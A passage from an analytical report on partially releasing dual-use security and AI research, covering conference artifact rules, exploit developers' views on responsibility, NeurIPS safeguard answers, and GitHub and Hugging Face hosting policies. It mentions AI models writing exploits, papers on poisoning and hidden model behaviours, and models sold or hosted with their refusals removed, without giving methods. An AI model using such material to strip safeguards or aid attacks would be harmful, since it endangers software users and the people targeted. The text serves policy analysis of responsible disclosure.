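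In Anthropic's Firefox tests, newer models wrote working exploits without a finished one to copy. Epoch AI reports that leading models now find and exploit flaws in realistic systems on several independent benchmarks. So Rohlf's doubts about AI hacking in general are out of date, but the objection to the 2024 study still stands. That matters for measuring progress, because if GPT-4 was copying exploits in 2024, AI has improved at writing them even faster than the 87% would suggest.

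### What security conferences make authors share

Academic security conferences have since pressed authors to publish their artifacts, and some now refuse papers that withhold too much. USENIX, an American association for computing research, runs one of the most prestigious of these conferences. For the 2026 edition, it required authors to share their artifacts publicly and permanently or to justify each omission when they submitted the paper. If reviewers rejected the justification, the authors had to share the material or lose their place at the conference.

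USENIX accepted that researchers might have good reasons to withhold some things, such as interview transcripts or exploits for unpatched flaws, but they still had to publish the rest. Someone who could not publish a dataset, for example, still had to publish the code. For the sensitive part, USENIX recommended a restricted-access archive, which keeps the file permanently and lets others request it. It did not accept personal websites or GitHub for the public part, presumably because authors can delete files there.

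The four main conferences differ considerably. The table is based on the calls for papers and artifacts from USENIX, ACM CCS, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy and the NDSS Symposium.

| Conference | Must authors share artifacts? | What the rules say about withholding |
|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security 2027 | Yes, everything they can make public | Allowed for licensing, "adversarial risk" or harm to the people studied, with an explanation |
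| ACM CCS 2026 | Yes, if the paper's contribution depends on them | Partial, synthetic or redacted versions are welcome; an unjustified gap can count against the paper |
| IEEE Security and Privacy 2027 | No, but strongly encouraged | No justification required |
| NDSS 2026 | No, optional after acceptance | No justification required |

ACM CCS in effect recommends partial release. Its organisers want reviewers to have enough material to assess the method, and a toy dataset can be enough for that. But readers may still be unable to recompute the reported numbers, as with the Algospeak study.

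The IEEE conference is lenient about artifacts but strict about warning defenders. Authors who have found a flaw must report it by the deadline for replying to reviewers, unless the organisers grant more time in exceptional cases. The reporting rule helps the people who have to repair the software, while an artifact rule mainly helps those who want to check the paper.

Under USENIX's rules for 2027, authors who cannot publish an artifact should give it to the reviewers in confidence if at all possible. Fang and colleagues could probably have withheld their prompts from the public under these rules as an adversarial risk, but the reviewers would have expected to see them. The group would also have had to publish its other artifacts or explain why it could not. A reviewer with the agent's output could have checked Rohlf's explanation in an afternoon.

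The exception's effect depends largely on how strictly reviewers apply it, since USENIX does not define "adversarial risk" and most work on attacks carries some. The confidential check helps only the reviewers, so other readers have to trust them or ask the authors.

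## Who is responsible for misuse after a partial release

An author who withholds part of a tool may hope both to make misuse harder and to escape responsibility for any misuse that still happens. Responsibility here can mean having helped to cause the harm, being blamed for it, being legally liable for it, or having had the power to prevent it.

The person who discloses a flaw may not be the one who builds or uses the attack. Al Alsadi, Kustosch and colleagues, in *Oh, what people would do with my knife?* (2026), interviewed 16 people who write proof-of-concept exploits. One of them, identified as P12, had found a flaw in a Microsoft website and mentioned it in an anonymous online community. Another member turned it into a more powerful attack and, by P12's account, took the servers down for two or three minutes. When P12 asked for the finished code, the other person logged out.

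P12 helped cause the outage but did not carry it out. The attacker deserved most of the blame and was the obvious person to prosecute, but nobody knew who it was. P12 could have prevented the attack by keeping quiet, and Microsoft could have prevented it by fixing the flaw first.

Withholding part of a tool affects each kind of responsibility differently.

| Kind of responsibility | What usually changes when an author withholds a part |
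|---|---|
| Causing the harm | The author still contributes, but someone else has to supply the missing part |
| Being blamed | Some of the blame moves to whoever completes or misuses the tool |
| Being legally liable | Probably little, since AI laws rarely reach the authors of small tools anyway |
| Having the power to prevent it | The author controls the missing part until a substitute appears, but has no control over the rest |

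An author who withholds the weights therefore keeps more power over misuse than one who publishes everything, but will probably get less blame. That is fair if the missing part is hard to replace, but less fair in a case like DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft published without the code for generating its replies. According to the paper, "the onus of decoder implementation resides with the user". Yet Shevlane found that one of its authors had used the project's GitHub page to link to other people's versions of the missing code. Users could get the whole chatbot by following a link, so withholding the code shifted some of the blame from Microsoft to them but prevented almost no misuse.

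### How exploit developers see their responsibility

P9, another of the developers, compared an exploit to a knife, which one person uses to feed a family and another uses to kill. Al Alsadi and colleagues call this reasoning "responsibility externalization". Developers who believe that exploits are neutral tools can keep writing them despite the risk of misuse, because they hold the user responsible. A doctoral student told Shevlane much the same about AI research, saying that researchers provide tools and that what people do with them "is very much up to them".

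Making a tool is different from misusing it, as the comparison with a kitchen knife suggests. But a kitchen knife is made for cooking, while an exploit is made for breaking into software, whether a tester or a criminal runs it. Exploit developers also decide how much skill their users will need. Some developers in the study were content to show a crash, while P8's ideal was an exploit that takes complete control of a system once the user types in its address. A developer who publishes an exploit like that has done nearly all of the attacker's work.

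The term may also make these developers sound more comfortable than they are. When discussing neutral tools, Al Alsadi and colleagues quote only P9 and do not count how many others agreed. P9's remark ends with the knife's maker wondering what people will do with it, which sounds more like worry than indifference.

Several of the others had limited what they published. P1 helped write a full exploit that "ended up in the wrong hands" and affected several organisations, and he distanced himself from the work afterwards. P10 publishes only after a patch is out and users have had a few months to install it. P8 holds back his most powerful exploits for a year or two. P4 rarely shares his real code even with the software's maker, because he had heard of people who submitted an exploit privately and saw it online a few days later. Only P1 described actual misuse of his own work, but none of the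 four behaved as if misuse were purely the user's problem.

Software makers influence these decisions more than anything else, according to Al Alsadi and colleagues. One participant, P12, reported a flaw to Microsoft without result, then published his code online. He says a patch arrived three days later. Microsoft could have fixed the flaw sooner, so it deserves some of the blame for the delay. But Windows users, who had no part in the dispute, were at risk for those three days.

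A sample of sixteen people is too small to show how common any of these attitudes are. All were men, and the researchers found them through social media, conferences, colleagues and other participants' contacts. Developers who worry about privacy or the law may have stayed away, and those who took part had reason to present themselves well. The researchers checked many of the accounts against public records or live demonstrations, which can confirm that someone wrote an exploit but not why he withheld it. At least some participants were frank. P12 admitted that he used to sell exploits and had once used a flaw in Facebook's chat for his own purposes for about two months.

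### A duty to limit one's own part

The author of a dual-use tool may have a duty not to release the withheld part even if, as critics of withholding often say, someone else will supply it.

A locksmith should refuse to copy a key for a customer who seems to be planning a burglary, even if another locksmith will do it. The other locksmith's willingness makes the refusal less effective, but it doesn't make helping acceptable. P2 took a similar view of exploits, telling Al Alsadi and colleagues that it is irresponsible to give weapons to people who can't handle them responsibly.

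The duty is also practical because, as Shevlane and Dafoe argued, researchers can jointly withhold work only if they ignore the excuse that someone else will publish it.

I would not take this argument further, because it can justify withholding part of a tool without showing that doing so prevented any misuse. How much withholding limits an author's part in misuse also depends on what else they release. An author who withholds the weights but publishes the training code, data and instructions may not have limited their part very much if training takes an afternoon.

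### Requests, licences and hosted access

Authors have little control over a tool once they have published it. Shevlane points out that nobody owns the ideas in a conference paper. Its authors can demand a citation, but they need something else, such as a patent, to control how others apply the work.

Some authors only ask users to behave well. Salesforce researchers published CTRL, a text generator that became a substitute for GPT-2, under a very permissive licence and asked users not to promote or profit from violence, hate, environmental destruction, abuse of human rights, or the destruction of people's health. They acknowledged in their paper that this request "has no legal force". They discussed the release with the Partnership on AI beforehand, and argued that self-regulation by scientists was not enough to govern misuse.

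The Salesforce researchers were at least honest about what their request to CTRL's users could do. They used it to tell users what they disapproved of, so a propagandist who used CTRL could not claim ignorance. But the request gave the researchers no power to stop that person and no grounds to sue.

Many companies now attach acceptable use policies to their models. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) contrasts these with model cards, documents that may list unsuitable uses but do not bind anyone. It also describes how difficult the policies are to enforce. Enforcement is difficult for a downloaded model because the developer normally can't see what people do with their copies.

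A developer that runs the model on its own computers can look for misuse, refuse requests and close accounts, which makes it much harder for the developer to deny responsibility for misuse. People could reasonably expect OpenAI to withdraw its faulty GPT-4o update, for example, but nobody could have expected the Salesforce group to withdraw CTRL from people who had already downloaded it.

### The NeurIPS question on safeguards

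NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has authors state in a checklist whether their paper describes safeguards for the responsible release of data or models with a high risk of misuse. Authors answer yes, no or N/A and add a short justification. The guidelines suggest usage rules, restricted access or safety filters. NeurIPS acknowledges that effective safeguards are difficult to provide and encourages authors to "make a best faith effort".

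Several recent papers cite a withheld model as their safeguard. *Capacity Allocation at the Source* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to change facts stored in a language model. It claims to have a safeguard because it releases only code, settings and instructions, and no edited model. *Poison-then-Hide* makes the same claim because it releases the code for its attack but none of the tampered models.

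Other authors give the opposite answer for the same reason. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) answers N/A because it releases no models or datasets. So does *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), which publishes its code but not the models it trained. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) answers N/A because any high-risk models will stay private. Under the guidelines, N/A means that the paper poses no such risks, so it is an odd answer for a paper that mentions high-risk models. Its authors probably took the question to be about what they were releasing, which is a natural reading.

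Some answers are better than others. *DACE* (2026), a paper on making safety training more robust, withholds the weights of the model that generates attacks, removes operational details from the published collection of attacks, and requires an agreement not to misuse the full version. *Improved Training Technique for Shortcut Models* (2025) answers yes only because its code will come with licences. A licence mainly covers who may copy and reuse the code, and it need not mention misuse.

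The biggest gap is that the question covers data and models but not code. Withholding a model may achieve very little if the code can rebuild it. Chen and colleagues, for example, edited publicly available models of up to 7 billion parameters, so anyone with a suitable chip can run the published code on the same models and get an edited copy.

Another checklist item makes this worse, because under it other researchers should have a way to use or reproduce a new model if the model is a paper's main contribution. The easier the model is to reproduce, the less protection withholding it provides, so an author's convincing yes to either question weakens their yes to the other.

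Chen and colleagues' method is meant to correct outdated or mistaken facts, and similar methods were already public. Elsewhere in the checklist, they say they see no direct harmful consequences. N/A would probably have been the more accurate answer on safeguards too. The question seems to encourage authors to describe an ordinary decision not to upload a model as if it were a precaution.

Reviewers can see whether a public repository contains the model, and with enough time and computing power they could test whether they can rebuild it from the code. They can also compare the checklist with the paper. For instance, Fillies and colleagues cite controlled access to their Algospeak material as a safeguard, but they write in their abstract that the study provides the dataset. Reviewers cannot check whether authors have shared a model privately, whether they will keep it private after the conference,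 or whether people who sign an agreement will obey it.

### Platforms that host the files

Once an author has published something, the website that hosts it may be the only party that can still restrict the official copy. Two of the most important hosts are GitHub, for code, and Hugging Face, for models.

In 2021 GitHub, which Microsoft owns, removed proof-of-concept code for flaws in Exchange, Microsoft's email server software. Vumetric's *GitHub Updates Policies on Vulnerability Research, Exploits* (2021) reports that members of the security community raised concerns and that GitHub then proposed new rules. In the final version, announced in *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021), GitHub explicitly permits dual-use security research and assumes that people who post it mean well.

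GitHub still forbids direct support for unlawful attacks that cause technical harm. It may also restrict dual-use code in rare cases of very widespread abuse, when attackers are using GitHub itself to deliver the code. It usually does this by requiring people to log in to see the code, and it lifts the restriction later if it can. It does not try to remove every copy. It also recommends that authors label potentially harmful code and give a contact address, so that people can take complaints to them before going to GitHub.

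This policy leaves most decisions with authors. It would presumably have allowed most of the React2Shell exploits that appeared on GitHub in December 2025, including the poor copies. GitHub is stricter about npm, a service that programmers use to install code into their own software, because it does not regard npm as a place for research. This distinction is sensible because people usually read an exploit on GitHub before running it, but may install an npm package without reading its code.

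Models with their safeguards removed pose a harder problem for Hugging Face. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article for the news site Transformer, that Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with labels such as "uncensored" in July 2026. 何 (2026) reports in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* that Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models intended to damage systems or gain unauthorised access.

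In early October, Hugging Face took down a version of the open-weight model GLM-5.3 described as being for offensive hacking. Other models by the same developer stayed up, including another version of GLM-5.3 that supposedly refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. This suggests the description mattered more than what the model could do. If so, a developer could keep a similar model online by describing it more carefully.

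Two experts disagree about whether such models should be available at all. Alan Woodward, a security specialist, sees obvious risks but accepts that professionals can use the models to investigate flaws. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits do not outweigh the risks, and notes that nobody controls a model after its release.

A model removed from one site may reappear on another. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes models from Civitai, another hosting site, that people had re-uploaded to Hugging Face. Hugging Face bans sexual content made without consent, but 404 Media found no explicit ban on models that recreate real people. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* summarises a rule that users must act to reduce the risk of misuse before they upload anything. This puts the first duty on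 the uploader, who may have removed a model's safeguards on purpose.

Hugging Face has more control over Spaces, where people use AI tools on its site, than over files they have downloaded. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* found almost no safeguards in Spaces. Seven of the nine image-editing tools it tested produced fake nude images without any attempt to get around a safeguard, according to OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026). Hugging Face has a much weaker excuse for misuse in Spaces because it can switch off a tool there at any time.

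### What the law covers

The best-known American AI laws do not cover most of the authors discussed here. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both apply to large frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. That category excludes the Stanford group that built the photo locator and individuals who write exploits at home.

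Federal policy leaves similar gaps. 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026) reports that the US government introduced a voluntary framework in August under which major developers have new models checked before release. The framework does not cover open-source models, and no federal policy requires developers to build in specific safeguards. The article covers a start-up that sells a version of GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, complained that American companies were selling dangerous capabilities without regulation.

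Developers of small tools may still face older laws, such as computer crime laws. P14 told Al Alsadi and colleagues that he avoids work on unpatched flaws because of legal restrictions. P11 never threatens a software maker with a publication date, partly because threats make lawyers more likely to get involved. Al Alsadi and colleagues want legal protection for researchers who act in good faith, based on their intentions and choice of target rather than how sophisticated their exploit is. Under such a rule, withholding part of an exploit might help show good intentions, but it would not guarantee protection.

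Lawmakers can also regulate a harmful use directly. AI Forensics writes that the European Union is moving towards a ban on apps that create fake nude images. Such a ban would probably apply mainly to whoever offers the finished app. It would be harder to apply to a researcher who published one component, whether or not they withheld another.

### What a release note should state

Because there is so little law to rely on, outsiders mostly have to judge a partial release by the author's explanation, and sometimes the author gives none. Shevlane found that Google, Microsoft and Facebook had all quietly withheld models because of possible risks. One was a Facebook poker program that players could have used to cheat. Shevlane could not get interviews with the people behind these projects.

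A short release note would make such decisions much easier to assess. It should state what is missing, what rebuilding it would take, whom the author expects the omission to stop, and when the author will review the decision. For the hypothetical classifier that finds posts by people in debt, the note might look like this.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What is missing? | The 10,000 real posts and their labels. The code and 200 invented posts are public. |
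| What would it cost to rebuild? | About $73 and four hours' work with a language model, or $2,500 and 167 hours by hand |
| Who should this stop? | People who cannot program or will not spend an afternoon on it. It will not stop a fraudster who can program. |
| When will the authors review it? | In six months, or sooner if someone publishes a similar dataset |

Writing this down might lead the authors to decide that $73 is too weak an obstacle to justify the trouble it causes other researchers, and to publish the data, or it might convince them that the tool is dangerous enough to withhold the code as well.

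The cost is the easiest entry for outsiders to check. NeurIPS already asks authors to state in its checklist how much computing power each experiment took, so a reviewer could multiply that by the price of renting the chips. This estimate would be rough, because some people get computing power free, as the students who copied GPT-2 did. A good note would therefore mention cheap or free ways to get the withheld part, without giving directions. An attacker might learn from this that rebuilding is affordable, but someone capable of doing it could usually work that out from the paper.

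The third answer commits the authors to a claim that can turn out to be wrong. Anyone can check "We expect this to stop people without programming skills for a year" by looking for a public copy a year later, while "We withhold the model to prevent misuse" is hard to disprove. If enough authors wrote such notes, researchers could begin to measure how long substitutes take to appear, which Commey had to assume.

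A review date matters because withholding stops protecting anyone once a substitute appears, but it still inconveniences researchers who need the original. OpenAI set itself such a date for GPT-2. An academic group should also say who will do the review, since the student who built the tool may have left by then.
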